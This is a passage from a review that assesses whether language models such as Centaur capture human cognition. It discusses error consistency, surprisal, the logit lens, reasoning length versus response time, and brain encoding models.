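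Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further, using the four tasks on which Centaur predicted people best. In one of them, participants learn which trees grow well in which garden. Liu and Ding changed the transcripts in three ways:

- they deleted the instructions but kept the description of each trial;
- they deleted everything except the participant's choices;
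- they replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, whatever else the text contained.

Without the instructions, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. It also beat them on all four with the misleading instruction, although a participant who followed that instruction would have pressed J every time. With only the list of choices, it beat them on two of the four. In all three conditions, it did significantly worse than with the original text, so it does make some use of the context.

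The most informative result comes from the transcripts that contain only the choices. They leave out the garden task's trees, gardens and rewards, so nobody could learn from them which trees to plant. Centaur must have relied on patterns in the choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. People do have such tendencies, so a model that has learned them has learned something true about people. But outscoring a specialised model is then poor evidence that Centaur learns about trees and gardens as people do.

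The result with the misleading instruction is harder to interpret. If a transcript begins with "always answer J" but then shows someone pressing both buttons, that person is ignoring the instruction, and a good predictor should expect them to keep ignoring it. The test shows that Centaur does not treat instructions as a participant would, but it doesn't show that Centaur failed to understand them. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, though they add that this does not invalidate the general approach.

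*Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument with a thought experiment. A demon, named after Zenon Pylyshyn, can completely describe any task, including the procedure a participant uses. It compares the procedures Centaur uses in each pair of the 160 experiments, 12,720 pairs in all, and always finds the same one, which is to read a text and produce the next token. Orr and colleagues conclude that Centaur performs one task in 160 versions, and therefore lacks the generality its makers claim for it. In their view, Centaur reads a story about someone taking part in an experiment and predicts how the story continues, rather than taking part itself.

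The point about stories fits the experiment with the misleading order. The comparison of procedures is less convincing because its result depends on how detailed the descriptions are. Described equally coarsely, a person in a computer-based experiment always reads a screen and presses a key. Small transformers that add numbers on a clock face all read two numbers and produce a third, but some multiply coordinates and others average them. Centaur may also use different intermediate steps for different experiments, which researchers could only find out by looking inside it.

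### Matching the score without the training

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* tests whether other models can match Centaur's score on the two-step task without training on human choices. The researchers gave five general-purpose language models a file describing a possible pattern of rewards, which the models could consult as they answered. The best, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 0.54, close to Centaur's 0.51 (lower is better). The other four scored between 0.55 and 0.58, still better than the specialised model's published score of 0.61. If systems built in other ways can get nearly the same score, the score is weak evidence for any particular mechanism.

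That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment gives it limited support. Centaur's score comes directly from the probabilities it assigns. The team could not always obtain probabilities from the other models, so they asked for each choice 150 times and counted how often it matched the human one. They used a temperature of 0, which is supposed to make a model give its most probable answer every time. The answers still varied a little, but their frequencies at that setting are a poor estimate of the model's probabilities. The paper says that these results are not strictly comparable with Centaur's.

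In a control experiment, the team removed information about the current trial's reward from the file. Llama 4 Maverick's score then rose to 0.669 and GPT-5.1's to 0.688, close to the 0.693 that coin tossing would give. Participants learn the reward only after choosing, so the models' earlier good scores seem to have depended on information that people did not have. This makes it doubtful that general-purpose models can match Centaur under the same conditions. Like the two ARC-AGI-3 results, the experiment shows how much a score can depend on the material a model receives.

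The same team then graded Centaur on the Minimal Cognitive Grid. It scored 0.96 out of 1 for matching human performance on the two-step task but only 0.17 for structure, because it met one of four requirements taken from theories of human learning. It meets the requirement to keep earlier events available, but it lacks a human-like memory limit and does not update its weights during the task. The fourth requirement is to work out a spaceship's value from where it is likely to fly and what is there. The paper marks Centaur as failing this because its design contains no explicit table of flight probabilities. But trained networks can acquire procedures that nobody designed, so the design alone isn't enough to tell whether Centaur computes something equivalent.

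### Testing what people cannot do

Most of Centaur's tests check whether it does what people do, but researchers can also test whether it fails where people fail. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues argue that the original tests were not severe enough to show whether Centaur reproduces the effects that matter most to psychological theory. They also argue that it lacks the most basic limits on human cognition, so it behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment.

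People can usually repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. A press report quoted in ArnoldIT's *The human mind in software it is alive* (2025) describes a test by Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues in which Centaur recalled up to 256 digits. This is not surprising in a transformer, whose attention heads can access every earlier token, but it counts against the claim that Centaur can simulate people in any experiment that can be put into words.

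Adding digit tests to Centaur's training data would presumably lead it to make mistakes beyond seven digits. That would improve the match with human answers but weaken the evidence that Centaur thinks the way people do. People forget digits because their memory is limited, whereas the retrained model would still have all the digits available and would have learned when to get them wrong.

Bowers and colleagues' last objection is that even a model that passed all these tests would only predict human behaviour, whereas the purpose of cognitive science is to explain it. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, give an example from physics. Researchers trained a model on the paths of simulated planets that obeyed Newton's laws. It predicted the paths very accurately but failed on related physics problems, which suggests that it had not learned the laws. The true process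 was simple and had generated every example in the training data. Human choices come from a far more complicated process, so there is even less reason to assume that a model trained to predict them will learn that process.

A model's predictions can still be useful when its mechanism differs from the human one. If Centaur can predict which version of an experiment is likely to show a large effect, psychologists can use it to plan better studies without assuming that it thinks like their participants. To do this, they need to know where its predictions fail.

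### Whether two systems fail on the same questions

Two systems can have the same accuracy but get different questions wrong. **Error consistency** measures how much their mistakes overlap beyond the amount expected from their accuracies alone. It uses Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement.

Suppose we mark each answer only as right or wrong, and count two systems as agreeing on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated and their accuracies are p and q, they should agree on a proportion

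pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

of the questions. Error consistency is then

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

For example, suppose a model and a person each answer 90% of 200 questions correctly, so each makes 20 mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, we would expect them to get only two of the same questions wrong, and their expected agreement would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they instead share 11 mistakes, each makes 9 that the other avoids, so they agree on 182 questions, or 91%. This gives κ = (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. If they had made all the same mistakes, κ would be 1.

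Such an overlap is much more informative than equal accuracy, but it could also arise because some questions are harder than others for almost any method. A long sum gives every pupil more chances to slip, whether the pupil works in columns or rounds. We therefore need to know how consistent two people are with each other, and how consistent the model is with systems known to work differently. A κ of 0.5 between a model and a person would be impressive if the model's κ with those other systems were only 0.1, but not if it were also 0.5.

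The measure also doesn't distinguish between different wrong answers. If one pupil answers 85 to 36 + 59 and another answers 96, the formula counts this as agreement because both are wrong, even though the two answers suggest different methods. When questions allow many wrong answers, comparing the answers themselves is also useful.

κ also works poorly for systems that rarely make mistakes. Suppose the model and the person each get only two of 200 questions wrong. If they share neither mistake, κ is about −0.01, but if they share one, it jumps to about 0.5. Once a model scores 99.9% on a benchmark, researchers have almost no mistakes to compare and need harder or stranger questions.

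Unequal accuracies also limit κ. If one system is right 90% of the time and the other 80%, κ cannot exceed about 0.62, even if the weaker system fails on every question that the stronger one gets wrong. It is therefore safer to compare κ between pairs of systems with similar accuracies.

### Choosing questions on which models disagree

Most ordinary questions are a poor way to choose between two models because both models give the same answer. If two language models agree on which of two sentences is more probable for 95 out of 100 randomly chosen pairs, only the other five pairs can show which model is closer to people. Golan and colleagues (2023) used **controversial sentence pairs**, selected so that one model gives the first sentence a higher probability and the other model prefers the second. When researchers ask people which sentence seems more likely, every answer contradicts at least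 one model's prediction.

Every controversial pair helps test which of the models that produced it better matches people, but it doesn't test those models against any others. Two models may also share a flaw that their disagreements can't expose, and the better match may still be a poor one. Because the pairs are deliberately unusual, a score on them doesn't estimate everyday agreement. A model that agrees with people on 60% of them might agree on nearly all ordinary pairs.

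Researchers can apply the same idea to data they already have. Binz and colleagues did so for an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, liked them. The original study had considered three strategies people might use: counting the favourable ratings, following the most reliable expert who rated the products differently, or adding up the four experts' ratings with weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

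The team asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the participants' choices. It suggested, among other things, that people count the favourable ratings and follow the best expert only to break a tie. This rule fitted the data better than the three original strategies but worse than Centaur. Its AIC, a measure where lower is better, was 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. The team then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule predicted badly. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer favourable ratings, seemingly because a more reliable expert liked it.

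Suppose experts 1 and 4 like product A, while experts 2, 3 and 4 like product B. The suggested rule favours B by three ratings to two, but a person who follows the best expert, expert 1, chooses A. When people choose A often enough in such cases, random mistakes can't plausibly explain why they depart from the rule. The team replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of counting ratings and following the best expert, which lowered the score to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's.

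### What outputs can rule out

Outputs are most useful in cases like the product experiment. The tie-breaking rule made a definite prediction and people chose differently, so the team could reject the rule from their choices alone. Centaur was useful even though nobody knew how it worked, because it showed that those choices were predictable and therefore worth explaining.

A mismatch between a model and people is weaker evidence that their algorithms differ when other parts of the system, such as memory, also affect performance. Two pupils may both add in columns, but the one who tries to remember the carried digits will make more mistakes on long sums than the one who writes them down. Similarly, Centaur's memory for 256 digits rules out a human-like limit on its memory. It does not by itself rule out that Centaur and people weigh expert ratings in the same way, since that task requires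 keeping only a few ratings in mind.

A match leaves even more explanations possible. The team concluded from the product experiment that people combine simple strategies instead of adding up weighted ratings, but the team's final formula is itself a weighted sum. In it, following the best expert means giving the four experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, while counting gives each of them a weight of 1. If a person relies 80% on the first strategy and 20% on the second, the combined weights are 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. Someone who used neither strategy and just added up the ratings with those weights would have the same probability of choosing each product, for every possible pair.

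The data therefore count against the weights tested in the original study, but not against weighted sums in general. More choices of the same kind would not distinguish the two accounts, because both predict the same choices. The accounts differ only in their intermediate results, since only one of them has the person count the favourable ratings before deciding.

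## What timing, effort and strategy reveal

Cognitive psychologists study response times because a mental step that can't be seen in the answer may still take time. A single response time is hard to interpret because it also includes reading the question and pressing a key, so they change one feature of a task and measure how the time changes. For example, if a pupil takes half a second longer over 36 + 59 than over 30 + 59, the extra time probably comes from the carry, since reading and writing should take about the same time in both cases.

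This reasoning depends on assumptions that can fail. A pupil who sees a carry coming might work more carefully on the whole sum, so the half second would not measure the carry alone. Different processes can also produce the same increase in time with difficulty. Searching a longer list of names can take more time whether someone checks the names one by one or takes them all in at once with less attention for each.

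People also decide how long to think. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 12 million online games and found that players, especially stronger ones, thought longer in positions where further thought was more useful. A long response time can therefore mean that a problem needs many steps, or that the person expects more thinking to help.

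### Linking a model to a human measure

A language model has no obvious equivalent of a response time. Researchers need a **linking hypothesis**, a stated assumption that ties some quantity in the model to a human measure. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, describe four common kinds. Their example is a text version of Raven's matrices, puzzles in which people work out the missing item in a grid. A researcher could link a model to people's performance on these puzzles in any of these ways:

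- **prompting**: give the model the same instructions and options as people, and compare the answers;
- **surprisal**: assume that people find a completion harder if the model gives it a lower probability;
- **similarity**: compare the model's internal states, assuming that distances or directions among them correspond to relations people perceive;
- **process traces**: count the tokens the model writes before answering, and assume that more tokens correspond to more time or effort.

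Shah and colleagues warn that a good fit under one link may weaken or disappear under another. A match is therefore evidence about the model and the link together, and a failed prediction could be due to either. They recommend trying several links, comparing several models, and concentrating on the conditions where rival theories predict different results.

### The Process Turing Test

Researchers can also look for signs of strategy in the order of a person's choices. In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player repeatedly picks from four decks of cards, some riskier than others. Two players may win the same amount even if one picks the same deck again after every win and the other keeps switching.

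In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) used such patterns in a "Process Turing Test". They chose 30 short tasks, mostly from cognitive psychology, covering memory, perception, decisions and planning. They kept data from 97 people and ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 through every task 50 times each. For each task they recorded one measure of performance, such as accuracy, and several "process features", such as how often a player repeats a choice after a win.

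On 13 of the 30 tasks, the performance of people and models did not differ significantly. The team then trained a classifier on each task to distinguish people from models, and scored it by its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen human run as more likely to be human than a randomly chosen model run. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On those 13 tasks, the average AUC was 0.88 with the process features but only 0.55 with performance alone.

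The result shows that behaviour can differ greatly even when scores are equal. It is weaker evidence about the steps behind that behaviour than the word "process" suggests, because many of the features are accuracies under particular conditions, such as accuracy on shapes turned by small and large angles in a mental rotation task. These features still measure answers, but separately for each condition. The classifier also had several features in one case and a single number in the other.

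Some of the differences may also come from the set-up. The models received screenshots and returned commands, which a separate program turned into clicks and key presses. In a CAPTCHA where the user selects the tiles that show a given object, people and models did equally well but clicked in different patterns. The models' patterns may partly reflect how they list tiles in a command. Even without such problems, a classifier could tell apart two pupils who use the same method, adding in columns, if only one checks every answer.

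Rmus, Hardy and Agrawal, three of the paper's four authors, work for Proof of Human, a human-verification company with a commercial interest in telling people from machines. That is a reason to want an independent replication, although the main limitations are visible in the study's design.

### Training a model to show the right strategy

Rmus and colleagues also asked whether training could remove the differences. They used three tasks they could present as text: the Iowa Gambling Task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task and the Information Sampling Task. In the card sorting task, players have to discover a sorting rule that changes without warning. In the information sampling task, they pay to uncover numbers before choosing between two options.

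The team tested Centaur, the model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, and trained other models in two ways. The simpler way was to predict each human action. The other added a penalty for differences in the process features:

training loss = prediction error + λ × Σ wₖ((fₖ − μₖ)/σₖ)².

Here fₖ is the model's value for feature k, μₖ and σₖ are the human average and standard deviation, and the weights wₖ and λ set how much the penalty counts. If people repeat their previous choice 40% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a model that does so 70% of the time is two standard deviations away, so its penalty for this feature is 4 before weighting.

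The distance in the table below is the average difference between models and people on the features, in standard deviations. For the trained models, the figures are averages over five model sizes.

| Model | Distance from people | Runs classified as human |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.65 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.36 | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.07 | 0% |
| Centaur | 0.44 | 44% |
| Trained on actions | 0.40 | 42% |
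| Trained on actions and process features | 0.22 | 66% |
| The same, tested on features left out of training | 0.36 | 39% |
| The same, tested on a different task | 0.66 | 20% |

Training on process features worked well for those features, but the benefit hardly carried over to other tasks. On those tasks, models trained only on actions did about as well, with a distance of 0.62 and 17% of runs classified as human. If training on process features had taught the models to make decisions as people do, we would expect more of the benefit to carry over. However, the three tasks may call for different strategies, which could limit transfer even then.

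Even within a single experiment, how human-like a model appears depends on which of the two columns is used. The largest model trained on process features passed as human in 90.5% of runs, but its distance from people, 0.40, was the greatest among the five sizes. The smallest passed in 74% of runs, with a distance of only 0.06.

If a model was trained on process features, a match in strategy is weaker evidence that it uses the same algorithm as people, just as training on people's answers weakens the evidence from a match in answers.

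### Surprisal and reading time

Psycholinguists have long used reading times to study how people process sentences. Their most common link to a language model is **surprisal**, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a word in its context:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | earlier words).

Suppose that after "She put the letter in the", a model gives "envelope" a probability of 1/4 and "piano" a probability of 1/1024. Their surprisals are 2 and 10 bits. According to surprisal theory, difficulty increases linearly with surprisal. If each bit added 4 milliseconds, readers would spend 32 milliseconds longer on "piano" than on "envelope", other things being equal.

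Surprisal depends only on a model's output probabilities, so even a good fit to reading times cannot show how people form their expectations.

Garden-path sentences are a harder test. In "After the pupil answered the teacher smiled", readers tend to take "the teacher" as the person the pupil answered. They slow down at "smiled", which shows that this is wrong. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, cites work by Huang and colleagues (2024) as evidence that surprisal theory fails to predict these slowdowns, and notes that standard language models underestimate them. One explanation is that reinterpreting the sentence takes extra work that a word's probability does not capture. Another is that people's expectations differ from the models'.

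The second explanation is hard to rule out. Cotterell reports that Yoshida and colleagues (2026) trained language models further on people's reading times for garden-path sentences, and that the models' surprisals then reproduced the garden-path effects. The models still failed to reproduce another well-known effect, that people find "the boy who the girl saw" harder than "the boy who saw the girl". But the garden-path result shows how changing the model can rescue the theory after a failed prediction.

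Cotterell argues that such a rescue is always possible in principle. Take any measure of difficulty d and define the probability of each possible next word w as

q(w) = exp(−d(w)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(−d) over all possible next words. Taking logarithms gives

−log q(w) = d(w) + log Z.

In a given context log Z is constant, so surprisal under this model rises one-for-one with difficulty. If only three words could come next, with difficulties of 1, 2 and 3, the model would give them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Their surprisals, using natural logarithms, would be 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41, which are the difficulties minus 0.59. The construction would work just as well if people read the most common words slowest. It requires only a mild condition, which holds if the difficulty of ending a sentence has an upper limit.

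The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on letting the theorist choose any language model and letting each context have its own baseline, since log Z varies between contexts. A researcher who chooses a model before collecting reading times makes a prediction that can fail. Cotterell argues that such a failure counts against that model, but not against the general theory unless there is an independent reason to use only that model.

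Researchers used to assume, though they seldom said so, that readers' expectations match the statistics of text, so a model that predicts text better should also predict reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2023), whose work Cotterell discusses, found that as transformers grow larger, their surprisals first predict reading times better and then worse.

A defender can reply that people are trying to predict text as well as their limited resources allow. Cotterell accepts this, provided that someone specifies the limits without using the reading times they are meant to explain. Hahn and colleagues (2022), for example, assumed that readers remember only some of the earlier words and keep those that help them predict well. Three experiments on sentences with nested clauses supported the resulting predictions, which differed sharply from those of ordinary surprisal. However, the probabilities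 still came from GPT-2, so only the memory limit had an independent basis.

### Timing inside a forward pass

Every token passes through all of a transformer's layers, but the model's answer may stop changing at an earlier layer for some questions than for others. Researchers can look for this with the **logit lens**, which takes the vector at an intermediate layer and applies the step that normally turns the final vector into a score for every token. This gives the probabilities the model would have produced if it had stopped at that layer.

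Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to reading. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025) reports their finding that predictions from earlier layers corresponded better to fast measures, such as how long readers look at a word, and those from later layers to slower signals, such as the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. Cotterell adds that Kuribayashi and colleagues attribute the poor fit of large models to the use of only the final layer, since the models' middle layers still match reading times well. Even so, this doesn't support the assumption that better predictors of text make better models of readers, because a middle layer usually predicts text less well than the last one. Researchers also have to justify their choice of layer before they see the data.

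Jennifer Hu and colleagues looked for a more specific pattern. Asked for the capital of Illinois, people may think of Chicago before they settle on Springfield. At each layer, the team calculated

log P(Springfield) − log P(Chicago),

which is negative when the model favours Chicago. Suppose this difference is −0.5, −2, −1 and 1.5 at four successive layers. The model then changes its preference at the last layer, after favouring the wrong answer by as much as 2. The team recorded both the size of such a reversal and the layer from which the model consistently favoured the correct answer.

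They tested 18 language models on capitals, animal categories, gender stereotypes and logical arguments, and two vision models on images. The language models generally settled on the correct answer later when there was a tempting wrong one. Reversals were also larger on these questions for capitals and animals, but not for gender or logic. Medium-sized models tended to show the largest reversals. On capitals, for example, the smallest model favoured the tempting answer throughout, while the largest favoured the correct one from the start.

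The team then compared these measures with human data. The researchers logged every keystroke, including backspaces, as people typed the names of capitals. For the animal questions, they used existing recordings of how people's mouse movements curved towards the wrong option. In many cases, measures that summarised the changes across layers improved predictions of these data, compared with the final layer's probabilities alone. Larger models did not always predict the human data better.

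This brings researchers closer to the algorithm than final answers do, since two models can both answer Springfield after different intermediate states. But the logit lens does not show that later layers use the early preference for Chicago, or that they suppress it as a person might. The preference could also arise because Chicago appears near "Illinois" in text more often than Springfield does. Hu and colleagues compare summaries of model and human processing, and do not claim that particular layers correspond to particular moments in human thought.

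### Reasoning length and response time

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers train them by rewarding correct solutions. The length of this text is another possible measure of effort. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, Andrea Gregor de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested whether it predicts how long people take. They counted tokens instead of timing the models because a model's running time depends more on the computer than on the effort a problem requires, as MIT News explains in *The cost of thinking*.

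The published study used seven tasks, including arithmetic, logic and the ARC puzzles, in which people infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the main results for the model DeepSeek-R1. The correlation between reasoning length and human response time averaged 0.57 within tasks and was 0.97 across tasks. Arithmetic had the shortest reasoning and response times, and ARC had the longest. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) gives the range within tasks as 0.34 to 0.89.

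The correlation of 0.57 within tasks means that one measure accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other. The correlation across tasks is nearly perfect, but it compares averages for just seven tasks.

Later work found similar relationships in other tasks. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* examined content moderation decisions, while Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, used problems that require finding a plausible explanation. Arthur argues that the difficulty of such problems can't be judged from their form, which makes it harder for a model to imitate effort without searching for an answer. Reasoning length matched human effort in all three models tested, and did so more closely when the models could explore several lines of reasoning.

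Three published letters criticised the original study. Hu and Wang summarise them, and since Yueqing Hu wrote one of the letters, their account comes from a participant in the dispute:

- Vankov and colleagues (2026) changed the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote long passages for sums as easy as 2 + 2. They concluded that length may reflect a learned habit of writing at length.
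- Yueqing Hu (2026) argued that the written reasoning may help the model produce its next words without faithfully recording the computation behind them.
- Dujmović (2026) argued that similar patterns of behaviour do not show that two systems share a mechanism.

In their replies, de Varda and colleagues defended the correlation as a real regularity that needs explaining. They told Yueqing Hu that a chain of thought need not be faithful for its length to predict how much effort people put into thinking. This is right, because a measure of effort can be useful without describing the steps. They answered Dujmović by placing the similarity at the "rational" level, which concerns how a system should use limited resources on a problem. They did not claim a shared algorithm, so the two sides are closer on that question than the exchange might suggest.

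### Why different algorithms find the same problems hard

The pupil who adds in columns and the pupil who rounds can largely agree on which sums are harder, even though they use different methods. Suppose they add pairs of numbers with two, three, four and five digits, doing one sum with a carry from the units and one without at each length. Both take one second per digit. The column pupil takes another half second when there is a carry, while the rounding pupil takes it when there is none, because the final correction then crosses a ten.

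| Digits | Carry from units? | Column pupil | Rounding pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | 2.0 s | 2.5 s |
| 2 | yes | 2.5 s | 2.0 s |
| 3 | no | 3.0 s | 3.5 s |
| 3 | yes | 3.5 s | 3.0 s |
| 4 | no | 4.0 s | 4.5 s |
| 4 | yes | 4.5 s | 4.0 s |
| 5 | no | 5.0 s | 5.5 s |
| 5 | yes | 5.5 s | 5.0 s |

The correlation between their times over the eight sums is 0.90, and it rises to 1 if we average the two sums at each length. It is high because the number of digits affects both. But at every length, the harder sum for one is the easier sum for the other, and this comparison shows that their methods differ. Similarly, almost any method will need more work for an ARC puzzle than for a short sum, so the correlation of 0.97 across tasks is weaker evidence of a shared algorithm than it looks. A better test compares problems that differ only in a feature that affects one algorithm and not its rivals.

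Hu and Wang made such comparisons for arithmetic as part of a wider experiment, in which they ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B on six of the original tasks, leaving out ARC, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Correlations with human times within tasks ranged from 0.24 to 0.91, and the correlation across tasks was about 0.89 at every setting.

They take this as evidence that training fixes how a model distributes its effort, and that the setting only limits the total. This evidence is weak because the setting barely changed the length of the reasoning on arithmetic and had modest effects elsewhere, so the experiment could show little about what happens when effort changes. The statistical tests were also inconclusive. The Bayes factors, which compare the evidence for an effect of effort with the evidence against one, were between 0.41 and 0.43. By the usual convention, only values below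 about 0.33 count as moderate evidence for no effect.

The arithmetic comparisons are more informative. People were significantly slower on sums with a carry when the problems were written in numerals (p = 0.007), but not when they were written in words (p = 0.26). GPT-OSS-120B also wrote significantly more on numeral problems with a carry, at all three settings. The smaller model did not reproduce this pattern. Hu and Wang argue that a general habit of writing at length would not produce such a detailed match.

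That is probably right, and the result is what we would expect if the model and people both carry digits. But the evidence is limited, because a significant effect in one format and a non-significant effect in the other do not show that the two effects differ, and the paper reports no direct test of the difference. The model has also learned from text in which people explain column addition, so it may write an extra line about the carry whether or not it uses that line to get the answer.

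### When people give up and models continue

Response times also depend on when a solver stops. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Han-yu Wang (2026) reanalysed the data released by de Varda and colleagues to examine separately whether the same problems take longer for both people and models, and whether successful attempts at a given problem last longer than failed ones.

On the ARC puzzles, reasoning length followed the human order of difficulty only loosely, with rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30 for five reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, which does not write a separate chain of thought, showed no such relationship (−0.05). When Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle, people's successful attempts were about 27% longer than their failed ones. The models' reasoning was longer on failed attempts, and their ratio of successful to failed length was about half the human ratio.

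One reason may be that some people gave up early while others kept working without success. In the records of people's actions, the fastest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 edits to the grid, and the slowest quarter had 79. The models' failed reasoning contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait", than successful reasoning of the same length.

The pattern was similar on an intuitive reasoning task but less clear on a task about relations between objects. On the relations task, when Wang analysed the two groups separately, successful attempts were longer than failed ones in both. The groups differed only in a joint analysis of the problems they shared. Each model made only five to eight errors on this task, so the estimates are uncertain.

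These findings show a difference that the original correlations could not, but they do not prove that people and models solve the puzzles by different steps. Two pupils may both add in columns, even if one gives up after a minute and the other keeps trying. The chess players' times also depended on whether more thought was worthwhile. The data contain only one attempt per model at each puzzle, so Wang's comparison of successes and failures partly compares different models. Running one model many times on the same puzzle would show whether its own failures take longer than its successes.

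## What correlations between model states and brain activity show

Answers and response times don't show the steps that produce them. Brain recordings give an indirect view of those steps, so researchers also compare a language model's internal states with the brain activity of people who read or hear the same text. Many use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called **voxels**, often every two seconds. Others use electrocorticography (ECoG), in which electrodes on the surface of the brain record activity fast enough to follow single words.

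### Two ways to compare a model with a brain

An **encoding model** predicts the brain's responses from the language model's states. Researchers give the language model the same sentences that people read and record its state at one layer, which is a list of numbers x₁, x₂ and so on. A sentence has several tokens, so they take the state at the last token, or add or average the states of all of them. For each voxel, they then fit a weighted sum

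predicted response = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

to the recorded responses on a training set of sentences. The list can be longer than the number of sentences (it has 1,600 numbers in GPT2-XL, a large version of GPT-2), so they usually add a penalty for large weights to stop the sum from fitting noise. Finally, they keep the weights fixed and predict the responses to new sentences.

Here is a toy example with one number from the model and one voxel:

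| Sentence | Model | Voxel |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs bark loudly. | 1 | 3 |
| The old teacher smiled warmly. | 2 | 5 |
| Her brother sold the house by the river. | 4 | 8 |

If we train on the first two sentences, the best fit is 1 + 2x. For the third sentence it predicts 9, while the recorded response is 8. One way to score this is to compare the error with that of always guessing the average training response:

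R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions) / (squared errors of the average guess).

The average guess is 4, which is wrong by 4, so R² = 1 − 1/16 = 0.94. With many test sentences, researchers can also use the correlation r between predicted and recorded responses.

Recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model couldn't predict them exactly. Researchers therefore often divide r by the **noise ceiling**, an estimate of the highest correlation the noise allows. The result is the model's **brain score**.

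**Representational similarity analysis** (RSA) fits no weights. It tests whether sentences that are far apart in the model are also far apart in the brain. For each pair of sentences i and j, researchers calculate a distance between the model's two states, for example

d(i, j) = √((xᵢ₁ − xⱼ₁)² + (xᵢ₂ − xⱼ₂)² + …),

and another between the two patterns of brain activity. They then correlate the two tables of distances. In the toy example, the distances are:

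| Pair of sentences | Model | Voxel |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 1 | 2 |
| Second and third | 2 | 3 |
| First and third | 3 | 5 |

The correlation is 0.98. Many researchers correlate the ranks instead, which gives 1 here because both columns put the pairs in the same order.

### The high claim of 2021

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021), the most influential study of this kind, compared 43 models with three sets of recordings: fMRI from people reading short passages, ECoG from people reading separate sentences, and fMRI from people listening to stories. GPT2-XL did best overall, reaching nearly 100% of the noise ceiling on the passages and the sentences, and 32% on the stories. Earlier generations of models had reached 30 to 50% at most.

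These percentages make the correlations behind them look stronger than they are. The ceiling for the passages was 0.32, so a brain score of 100% means a correlation of about 0.32. A correlation of that size accounts for only a tenth of the variation in the recordings, and the rest was treated as noise.

Models that were better at predicting the next word had higher brain scores (r = 0.44), but better results on other language tasks were not associated with higher scores. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction. Untrained models with random weights also scored well above chance, which suggested that the transformer architecture itself makes a model more like a brain.

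### What else predicts the same brain activity

Both conclusions depend on what the models were predicting in the recordings. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same three datasets and found a problem with how the original study split sentences into training and test sets.

Brain activity at one moment resembles activity a few seconds earlier, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. Suppose a voxel's responses to three sentences of a passage are 5.1, 5.3 and 5.2. Anyone who has seen these can guess about 5.2 for the fourth sentence without reading it. The original study had divided the sentences into training and test sets at random, so the training set often contained neighbours of the test sentences. To measure the effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a model whose only inputs were which passage each sentence belonged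 to and which sentences were close together in time. With random splits, it predicted the passage data better than GPT2-XL did.

Keeping each passage whole, in either the training set or the test set, fixes this problem. The passage-only model then scores zero by design, while GPT2-XL still predicts some of the brain activity. With random splits, the early and late layers of GPT2-XL scored highest on the passages, but with whole passages the middle layers did. A claim about which layers of a model are most like the brain could therefore depend on how researchers split the data.

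Even with whole passages, sentence length and position within the passage accounted for essentially everything the untrained GPT2-XL predicted. An untrained network carries information about length because one of its nonlinear steps gives every token a slightly positive average value. When researchers add up the tokens' values, longer sentences get larger totals. The toy example has the same flaw, since the voxel's responses of 3, 5 and 8 are just the sentences' word counts.

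For the trained GPT2-XL, the team calculated how much of the brain activity it explained could also be explained by a set of simpler features S:

share = 1 − (R² of S and GPT2-XL together − R² of S alone) / (R² of GPT2-XL alone).

If GPT2-XL explains 4% of the variation, the simpler features explain 3.5%, and the two together explain 4.5%, the share is 1 − 1/4 = 75%. The team added features step by step for the two experiments in the passage data:

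| Features in S | 384 sentences | 243 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| The same, plus static word vectors | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| The same, plus word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| The same, plus sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

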